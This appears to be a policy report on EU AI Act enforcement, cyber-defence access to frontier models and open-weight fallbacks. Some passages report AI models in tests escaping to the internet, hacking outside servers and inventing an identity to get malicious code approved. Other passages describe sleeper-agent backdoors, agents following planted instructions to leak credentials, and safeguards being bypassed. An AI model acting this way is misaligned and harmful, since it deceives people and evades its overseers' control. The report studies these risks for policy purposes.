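The European Commission's *Article 91* lets officials hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a formal request. Much of the work may therefore happen in meetings. A developer risks a fine if it ignores the formal request or answers it with false information.

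An evaluation can go much deeper. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July, lets the Commission ask for the source code, the weights and access to the machines that host the model, up to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not restrict the model in ways that would spoil the test, and the Commission can make it switch off any logs that would record what the testers do. In Anthropic's talks with ENISA, it was an open question how much the company could see of EU systems. In a formal evaluation, the Commission can largely decide such matters itself.

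This is formally a stronger right than UK AISI has, since Britain depends entirely on developers' goodwill, as Farrell points out. But the weights of a frontier model are useful only to people with the skills and computers to run it. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. That could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, because developers are among their main customers.

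If an evaluation goes badly for the developer, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows measures ranging from a repair to a full recall. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. The July regulation lets the Commission skip this process and keep a model off the market immediately if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A European ban could therefore come nearly as fast as Lutnick's letter did, but the Commission would have to identify a rule that the developer appeared to have broken.

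The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### Why testers cannot pass the model on

The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but still had no access to it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier promised that the Commission would get access "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August, as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The new powers could give the Commission access to evaluate the model, but the grid company needs access to use it in its operations.

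Suppose the AI Office obtains Mythos and tests whether it could take over a simulated substation. The European Commission's *Article 92* permits such a test only to check that the developer complies with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk, and the July regulation limits access to what the test requires. The AI Office could not give the grid company's engineers a login to search their own code with the model. Outside experts could not either, because they must keep what they learn confidential. ENISA and the national cyber agencies have no power under Article 92 to demand the model.

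The Action Plan keeps the same division. The planned European testing capacity would assess the risks of models, while a separate platform would let organisations test them for defence. Organisations using the platform would have to bring their own access keys, so a grid company without an account would have no model to test.

One good reason for the separation is that a developer would have more cause to fight an inspection in court if officials could then give its product to other users. An evaluation can still help the grid company indirectly, because officials who have tested a model can warn operators which kinds of attack to expect.

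### A power to exclude

The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers in June 2026, but they would probably not have shortened the American cut-off, because Anthropic broke no duty under the AI Act when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Companies that build products on a developer's model can complain to the Commission about breaches of the Act, but refusing to sell is not a breach.

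The Commission's harshest measure against a model is to take it off the European market, which would have the same effect on the grid company as the American order. A ban would also do little to prevent cyber attacks, because an attacker outside Europe could still use the model against a European grid. Bans make more sense for products that mainly harm their users.

Competition law sometimes obliges a dominant company to supply others. The EU's Court of Justice set a demanding test in the *Bronner* case of 1998, about a newspaper that wanted to use a rival's home-delivery network. The service must be indispensable to the applicant's business, and the refusal must be likely to eliminate competition from the applicant and have no objective justification. A grid company seeking access to Anthropic's models would struggle to meet this test, because it does not compete with Anthropic, it can turn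 to OpenAI, and Anthropic could cite safety or an American order as justification.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law in force since December 2023, is aimed at governments. It allows the EU to respond with measures such as tariffs when a foreign state uses trade or investment to force a particular decision on the EU or one of its members. Lutnick's order contained no demand of Europe, so it would be hard to treat as coercion under this law.

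### Models that developers keep out of Europe or in-house

All these powers depend on whether a model is on the EU market. Under the Act, a model is on the market if it is supplied for use there in the course of business, whether or not the customer pays. Anthropic therefore probably placed Mythos Preview on the market when it admitted European companies to Project Glasswing in June. The Commission's position was weaker in April, when the named partners were all American, although European agencies most wanted to examine the model then. This gives a developer that wants to avoid supervision a reason to leave Europeans out of its first group of partners, though nothing proves that Anthropic did so on purpose.

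The law is less clear about a model that only its developer uses. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a model can count as being on the market if the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. But the definition of putting a system into service covers a developer's own use only if that use is in the EU. In-house use of a frontier model by staff in a Dublin office might therefore bring it within the Act, but use only in San Francisco probably would not.

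The Commission's guidelines take a broad view and count internal use that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, although developers must notify the Commission of large models early and Article 55 covers risks from development. Farrell concludes that the AI Office can gain some oversight from the first stage of training if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe. A developer with no such plan could keep a dangerous model in-house indefinitely. Unreleased Claude models solved part of the mathematics behind two encryption standards, and this mattered to Europeans who use those standards, whether or not Anthropic sold them the models.

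### Military and national-security uses

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies the exclusion partly by the member states' responsibility for national security.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. The Act would still cover a model that Anthropic sells to thousands of companies, even if an army also used it. A system built only for the French armed forces would fall outside the Act, and the AI Office would have little basis for inspecting it. A member state that buys such a system has to negotiate safety terms without the backing of the Commission's legal powers.

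Between these cases, it can be hard to tell national security from ordinary public security, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers. A cyber agency that uses a model to look for foreign spies in the grid company's network could call the work national security. But protecting power grids is also a task under the EU's cybersecurity law, and the agency may use the same system for both purposes.

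### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models. In a test at OpenAI, a model used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests, and one model invented an online identity to get people to approve malicious code. These details come from *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

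Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It is debatable whether the Act required them to. Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A brief break-in might cause none of these. A developer could also argue that the Act did not yet apply to a model still in testing, although the exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

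*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. This was the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The Commission did not name the companies until October, when Henna Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests. The questions also covered copyright, so the number of requests is weak evidence of how many companies had safety problems.

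IT之家 reported that the AI Office had found the two American companies' voluntary explanations inadequate, and called the requests to them a formal investigation. That term is probably too strong. Under the July regulation, opening proceedings that could lead to a fine is a separate step, and the Commission can ask questions before taking it. The Commission had not announced any finding of a breach.

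By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, according to reporting by the news site Rapporteur cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

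In an open letter, three civil-society groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to make the Commission go further, through evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. Three months of questions is not obviously too slow, since the Commission needs facts before it can show that a developer broke a rule. The letter's stronger point is that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, starting with how much computing power they used in training, and the EU has little capacity to check.

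### Do strict rules delay releases in Europe?

Critics of EU regulation argue that it makes companies launch products late in Europe or not at all. Google, for example, opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after the Irish data protection authority complained that Google had given it too little information. Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to European iPhones about five months after their American launch, and blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its open-weight Llama model that could interpret images.

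These delays were real, but they involved consumer products and laws on privacy and platforms. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic released Fable 5 to European customers on the same day as everyone else, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September was a better test, because the Commission could by then impose fines, and ENISA had the model that same month. The long wait for Mythos had much more to do with Washington and Anthropic's choice of partners than with European law. But developers do not announce every product they decide not to sell in Europe, so a few known launches cannot rule out a hidden effect.

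The Act also sets no waiting period. A developer must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk but does not need its approval to release it. Farrell wants to require approval, and compares frontier models with medicines and aircraft, which companies may not put on the market without permission. Such a rule would give Europe a say before release, but it would delay defenders' access to models already on sale elsewhere. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a two-month approval process would use up 29% to 50% of the time before attackers could download a comparable model.

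Farrell and others reply to the critics that rules give Europe bargaining power that Britain lacks. The evidence for this is thin so far. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April without a law to back it, while the Commission was still asking for access. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 five weeks after the Commission's powers began, which might suggest they helped, but Anthropic had already made its first offer in May and still withheld Mythos 5.1.

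A threat to fine a developer is more credible than a threat to ban its model, because a fine does not take the model away from European users. But the Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the Act, and it would risk a lawsuit if it used a safety inspection to make a developer give accounts to ENISA or the grid company. The Commission therefore has the most bargaining power over information and safeguards.

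Binding commitments might extend that power slightly, to the supply of models. If an evaluation found that a model posed a serious cyber risk, the developer could offer European defenders access before general release, arguing that early repairs reduce the risk. The Commission could then make the offer binding under Article 93. This would stretch the article's purpose, and the developer would have to make the offer voluntarily.

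## How would the Commission's access scheme work?

The AI Act does not let the Commission require developers to supply European customers, so the Action Plan tries to make supplying them easier. Its main measure is the Blueprint, guidance on how developers can give European organisations access to models with strong cyber abilities. The plan also includes a platform for testing such models on defensive work, a separate body to evaluate their risks, and possible joint purchases.

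| Measure | Who is responsible | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Commission, with ENISA | End of 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 | Apparently not yet open |
| Evaluation capacity | Whoever wins the Commission's call | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Joint procurement | Commission and member states | No date | The Commission has promised only to explore it |
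| Computing time for cyber defence | Commission and member states | No date | An aim |

The blueprint that von der Leyen received on 30 November was a different document. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) describes it as a set of ten proposals for using more AI in European industry.

### What the Blueprint should contain

The European Commission wants criteria suited to different types of organisation, such as EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. The Blueprint should also explain how to identify them. This is simple for a national cyber agency but harder for researchers, because some people who are good at finding flaws work alone.

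Applicants would have to meet security conditions so that their access does not create "undue risk". The plan does not list these conditions, but developers already ask for physical security keys and background checks on staff. A common European list would help most if an organisation could use the same proof of security with every developer.

The Commission also wants developers to share information early about planned access programmes. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it had already chosen its first partners. A month's notice would have given European agencies time to ask for a place.

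Organisations that get access should share what they learn about a model. If one hospital finds that a model's suggested patches often break a certain records system, other hospitals can avoid the same mistake. Organisations will need some persuading to do this, as ENISA gives critical organisations only 26.30 points out of 100 for sharing information with their peers, far below its other scores, according to Help Net Security.

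Europe could use joint procurement, in which several countries buy together, when it needs timely access to a frontier model for general use. One contract for hundreds of hospitals could secure a notice period and tighter limits on what the developer records, which a single hospital could hardly demand. But a joint contract does not guarantee delivery. In the first three months of 2021, AstraZeneca supplied only about a quarter of the Covid-19 vaccine doses the EU had expected under its joint contract.

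### Testing for defence and testing for danger

Organisations would use the platform to test whether a model is useful for defensive work such as finding flaws, repairing them and responding to attacks. Each organisation would bring its own tools and access key, the code that identifies its account to the developer. It would pay for its use of the model and be responsible for its test methods. ENISA, in coordination with the Joint Research Centre, would decide who may use the platform and would combine the results.

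Participants could let a model act freely on a simulated network, where a mistake would harm nobody. The Commission prefers to adapt existing cyber ranges and would build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies can contribute their own ranges and may receive combined results in return.

The rule about keys means the Commission does not have to buy access for everyone, but an organisation without a key could presumably test only open-weight models there.

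The evaluation capacity, by contrast, would judge how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards work. It would support the AI Office and help developers comply with the AI Act, but it would not certify models. The Commission also expects it to give early warning of risks in other fields, such as biotechnology. eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* notes that the Commission has not said which models it will assess or against which benchmarks.

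Some of this work has begun elsewhere. The AI Office has set up a consortium of the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The consortium will develop tests of offensive cyber abilities and carry out assessments on request. Its work may help prepare for the 2027 capacity, for which the Commission promised a separate call.

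Developers may be reluctant to cooperate with either body before releasing a model. Bertuzzi (2026) writes in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred UK AISI to evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. A European evaluator that works closely with the AI Office would lack that appeal.

### From a hospital's application to its first scan

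Suppose a regional group of six hospitals wants to use a model to search the software its engineers wrote to connect patient records with laboratory machines. Nobody outside the group has examined this code. The Commission's outline and the rules developers had published by autumn 2026 together suggest a likely route to access.

The group must first show that it qualifies. Health is a sector of high criticality under the NIS2 Directive, so the national authority that supervises the hospitals could confirm their status. Delays are most likely in countries that have been slow to put the directive into national law. The Commission was still urging governments to do so in July.

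Someone must then check the group's security, and the plan leaves open whether this would be ENISA, the national authority or the developer. Many hospitals pay an outside company to run their computers, and that company would presumably have to pass the check too. In ENISA's survey of such companies, 43% had gone a year without a cybersecurity assessment.

The developer decides next. The hospitals would probably apply for Anthropic's Defense Access and might have an answer in two days, but Anthropic could refuse them even if they met every European criterion. For Specialized Access, they would also have to pass a review that involves the US government.

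There may still be a lot to settle after an acceptance. Pisonero Hernández reported in June, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that talks had moved on to secure access arrangements after Anthropic made the offer. A hospital using a standard contract would have less to negotiate, but its own managers could still stop the project. The data-protection officer might object to Anthropic's 30-day retention of records, because an error log that an engineer pastes in could contain patients' names. A public hospital may also have to invite competing bids before it signs.

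Once it had a key, the group could ask ENISA for a place on the testing platform. Health is one of the sectors the platform should serve, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the platform may have no suitable simulated hospital, or the developer's terms may not allow the test. OpenAI, for example, lets Daybreak members use its models only for their own internal work. It is unclear whether internal work would include a test on a shared platform if ENISA passes the results on to others.

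The hospitals' IT director and medical managers would make the final decision on whether to use the model on real systems. Scanning a copy of the source code poses little risk to patients. Testing a flaw on a running laboratory system is riskier, so the managers might forbid it or wait for a quiet night. If the flaw is in the laboratory machine itself, the group must wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

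The group could also skip the European steps and apply directly to Anthropic, as organisations have been able to do since October. A European check would therefore slow the group down unless developers accepted it in place of some of their own checks.

### If the model disappears on a Friday night

The Commission wants the Blueprint to define what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws a model, but the plan does not name any specific actions. The June cut-off suggests what those actions would have to achieve and how quickly. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 11:21 p.m. Brussels time on a Friday.

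Suppose a similar letter arrives after the hospital group has come to rely on the model to scan its code every month and sort security alerts every night. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Fallback | What it could replace | How fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second American developer | Nearly everything, if its model is as good | Hours with an approved account, otherwise days or weeks | Washington can cut off both |
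| European developer | Some or most of the work, depending on the model | Hours with an account and tested software | May miss flaws that the American model finds |
| Open model on European computers | Alert sorting and many scans | Hours if already installed, otherwise probably weeks | Months behind the best closed models |
| Stored results | The list of known flaws and suggested repairs | Immediately | No new scans and no alert sorting |

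By October, ENISA had models from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO. If one company closed ENISA's account, the agency could use the others' models, unless the US government had blocked access to all three.

A European second supplier would not have that weakness. ENISA is testing how well Mistral's models can find, repair and exploit flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). ECO gives no results, so it is too early to count on Mistral as a replacement for Mythos.

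ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are also testing Chinese open-weight models (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). The research centre runs them on its own secure computers, which shows that a European public body can operate such models without a foreign host. But this is research, and a Commission spokesman told POLITICO that the Commission had no plans to use Chinese models for its own needs. The hospitals would not have to follow the Commission's example.

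However, the hospitals would need computers. The Commission says it "will aim" to provide computing time for cyber defence at AI Factories, the EU's centres for AI development built around public supercomputers. This is the only one of the plan's nine key actions without a date. If the hospitals had to install an open model for the first time that weekend, they would compete for machines and specialists with everyone else who had lost access.

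Stored results would let the hospitals keep repairing flaws during a cut-off. Suppose the last scan left them with 120 unrepaired flaws, and their staff can repair ten a week. That is 12 weeks of work, so an 18-day cut-off would barely affect the repairs. The hospitals would have to save the list themselves and guard it closely.

The nightly alerts are more urgent, since staff cannot use an old list of flaws to detect an intruder who arrives on Saturday. The Commission's IT department worries about attacks outside working hours and is preparing automatic defences for certain high-risk cases, according to a document described by ECO. A hospital whose automatic defences depend on a hosted foreign model needs a replacement that staff have already installed and tested.

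The EU would also need to know who had lost access to which models. It still lacks a shared, complete and timely picture during a crisis, according to ENISA's 2026 assessment as reported in InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026). A register of which organisations use which models, and what they have as a backup, would cost little to keep. ENISA could then help first where a cut-off was most dangerous. The register would need strong protection, because attackers could use it to choose targets.

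### How many users, and which countries first

A scheme that admits more hospitals protects more patients but creates more accounts to steal. To illustrate with invented rates, if each account had an independent 1% chance of theft or misuse in a year, one account for each of the 27 member states would mean a 24% chance of at least one incident. Ten accounts per country would raise that chance to 93%, and strict security conditions that halved the risk of each account would reduce it only to 74%. An incident would matter less if most users had a version of the model with stronger safeguards.

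If one approved security company scanned 50 hospitals' systems for weaknesses, only one set of accounts would need protection instead of 50. However, a thief who broke into that company might learn the weaknesses of all 50 hospitals at once.

Member states differ in how ready they are. On ENISA's index of national cybersecurity, 22 countries score between 60 and 80 out of 100, two score higher and three score between 40 and 60. National teams that respond to cyber incidents average only 54.76, and some are much less mature than others. Waiting for every country to be ready would shorten defenders' lead time in all of them, but admitting the best prepared first might leave the hospitals with the weakest defences waiting longest.

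Giving access first to the best prepared does less harm when countries use the same software, because one repair can protect hospitals in all of them. But whoever finds a flaw needs a safe way to report it. The number of member states with a national policy for such reporting rose from 7 in 2024 to 17 in 2026, which leaves ten without one.

The Commission could admit each organisation as soon as it meets the same criteria, and give extra help to applicants in weaker countries. This would be fairer than a quota and faster than a common start date. Some governments may not wait for either, since they can negotiate their own access for national security.

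Common criteria would also be less useful if developers could reject applicants who met them. Developers have some good reasons to keep this freedom. They may have information about an attack that they cannot share with ENISA, and they must obey American law. If criminals took over the account of a hospital that ENISA had vouched for, the developer would still be responsible under the AI Act for its model's risks. The Blueprint could at least recommend that developers decide within a fixed time and give reasons for a refusal.

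### Why guidance and not a law?

Even this modest recommendation would not be binding, because the whole Action Plan has no legal force, according to The Record. Bertuzzi writes that critics see it as another case of the EU producing paperwork instead of solving complicated problems. Von der Leyen herself described the underlying weakness on 30 November, when she said that Europe's progress "will be at the mercy of others" if it has to rely on foreign AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

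Some evidence suggests that binding rules work better, at least on the organisations that need protection. InfoCom reports that organisations in critical sectors told ENISA they invest in cybersecurity mainly to comply with regulation. But hospitals and grid companies already want access to the best models, so the scheme has to persuade the developers.

Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission would focus on enforcing existing rules and would not propose new legislation with the plan. Speed is a strong argument for this choice. The Commission promised the Blueprint within six months, while the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Attackers would catch up with the models that prompted a new law long before it took effect.

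A legal duty to supply European defenders could also lead a developer to keep its newest models off the European market. The duty would not have overridden Washington's order in June. It might have helped in April, before any known American order, whereas guidance alone would have let Anthropic choose its first partners.

The Blueprint may still have some influence through the AI Act. The Commission wants it to identify safety measures that developers can add to those they already take under the Code of Practice. A developer that followed the Blueprint could cite it when the AI Office asked how the developer prevents misuse. The plan does not commit the AI Office to giving this any weight, and such a commitment would be an easy way to make the guidance more attractive.

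Anthropic's October programme already has public criteria, which makes part of the Blueprint less necessary. But the programme's rules do not provide for the US government ordering a cut-off. The Blueprint would add most if it led developers to let ENISA or a national agency help review applications for the highest tier, and if it gave hospitals a fallback they had tested in advance.

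## Would open-weight models give Europe both control and security?

If a hospital or grid company were cut off from its AI model, an open-weight model would be the only fallback that neither its developer nor the US government could shut off, because the user would have its own copy. Attackers can have copies too, so open-weight models give Europe more control without necessarily making it safer.

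### What a downloaded model gives and takes away

The grid company could download GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai published in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion weights and comes under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. At one byte per weight it takes up 320 gigabytes, which one well-equipped server can hold. The company could disconnect that server from the internet, which would keep its code and the list of flaws in house. Its engineers could also train the model further on the grid's protocols and past faults.

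UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists stability as a benefit of open-weight models, because no provider can change or retire a model once the user has a copy. The grid company can test one version thoroughly and then rely on it for years.

Some open licences are more restrictive. The licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, leaves internal use free but requires certain businesses that host the model for others to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Smaller organisations would probably rent the model from a cloud company because it has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly nine times as many as GLM-5.3. Under the licence, a European cloud company might need the Chinese firm's consent to offer Kimi K3 to hospitals.

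A developer that publishes weights can no longer vet users or close accounts. UK AISI notes that people who have the weights can often easily undo refusal training. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but existing copies would keep running.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone altered them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

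### How far behind are open models?

Evaluators measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests, finding the closed model that an open one matches, and counting the months between their release dates. UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its simulated networks. In July 2026, it estimated the lag at four to seven months.

The US Commerce Department tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's general abilities as well as its cyber skills. For the newer GLM-5.3, NIST estimated a lag of about four months, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on a cyber index kept by the research group Epoch AI.

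| Evaluator | What the tests covered | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | General abilities | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| NIST | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Leading American models | About 4 months |
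| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

Open models lag behind closed ones in general capability as well as in hacking. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, had earlier estimated the general gap at four to eight months.

These figures depend heavily on the test. On The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulated company network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. DeepSeek is therefore probably more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks. UK AISI also did little to get the best out of the open models, which may have made them look slightly weaker than they are.

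Open-weight models can be far behind on the hardest tasks even when their average lag is short. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the multi-step cyber test The Last Ones once in ten attempts and completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. In a test of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

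By autumn the gap looked smaller on some tests. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The testing company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. DeepSeek reached 73% of the goals and a restricted OpenAI model reached 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. On the harder network, where the models had to get from one company into another, DeepSeek scored 21 out of 31 and OpenAI's model scored 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

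The lag is also shorter for a defender who gets the closed model late. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 by the end of August, before the Commission had confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. UK AISI cautions that it cannot predict from its result whether open models will repeat the big jumps that closed models made in 2026.

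### What open models have done for defenders

Evidence of successful defence is weaker than evidence of attacks in tests. In April CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, described an automated system it had built for defensive software testing. Several AI agents each look for one kind of flaw and share what they learn. For each confirmed flaw, the system writes a patch and can submit it to the developers for review. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU's paper, says that the system consistently found real flaws in serious applications, but gives no success rate. CERT-EU used "publicly available AI models", which could include hosted ones, so its experience is better evidence for using publicly available models in general than for using open-weight models in particular.

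CERT-EU advises organisations to search their own systems with AI before attackers do, and to have people check the results. Checking can be most of the work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. But in the original CyberGym study, people sorted through 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A grid company with two security engineers could spend months checking a list that long.

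An Epoch AI experiment designed to test attacks also led to one confirmed repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out how to attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of research. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed an unpublished flaw, which the team reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

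### What changes when the model is Chinese

The open models that lead these cyber tests, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, all come from China. Running one on a disconnected machine removes only some of the resulting risks.

| Risk | Does running the model locally remove it? |
|---|---|
| The developer or its government reads the user's code | Yes, if the machine has no outside connection |
| Someone abroad switches the model off or alters it | Yes, for the installed version |
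| The weights contain hidden harmful behaviour | No |
| Text planted in a file tricks the model into harmful actions | No, though isolation limits the damage |
| The model gives politically slanted answers | No |
| The developer stops publishing new versions | No |
| Customers or governments object to its use | No |

Hidden behaviour is hard to rule out because nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads source code. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer in any country could do this, though the experiment does not show that a Chinese developer has. For the grid company, the worst case would be a model trained to overlook certain flaws, because staff can check a flaw the model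 reports but not one it omits. Scanning the same code with a second model from another country would reduce that risk.

The evidence about planted instructions is better. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Some sent out login details in the simulation. An agent on a disconnected server could not send out passwords, but it could still damage files it had access to. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* notes that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the political slant it found was in the models themselves, though that hardly matters when a model reads grid software. These results are too old to settle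 how GLM-5.3 would behave.

If a developer stops publishing new models, its users keep the model they have, which gradually falls behind. The grid company would still have time to find another supplier, which it would not have after a sudden cut-off.

Political objections may matter more than technical ones. When NIST published the DeepSeek results, Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His June 2026 order gave Europeans a reason to apply that warning to American models. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 also created an opening for Chinese developers, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. The Commission has no plans to use Chinese models, and a public power company that chose one would have to defend the decision with little political support.

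### Should developers publish models that are good at hacking?

Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams rather than controlled by a few closed developers, Baptista and Chen reported in August. European organisations that waited months for Mythos have reason to agree. Low prices also mean a hospital can afford to scan its software more often.

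Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks many people overstated the danger. In early autumn he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more break-ins but no sudden collapse, and pointed out that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Since then, a wave of disclosures known as "Black October" has revealed critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because they let defenders repair the flaws, and the people who found the flaws may have used closed models.

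Supporters of a limit worry most about attackers nobody can monitor. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that criminal groups could use a privately run model at every stage of a break-in, from getting into a network to spreading through it. A security specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open tools to do the most harm to industrial systems and connected devices, which their owners rarely patch and often cannot fully list. A grid company has many such systems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also warned against open models with near-frontier cyber capabilities, though OpenAI, like Anthropic, would gain from having fewer free competitors.

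Z.ai accepted part of this argument. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and let selected security partners use the model under controlled conditions. Two weeks is enough time to find some flaws but not to fix them across Europe, where many companies take months to install critical patches.

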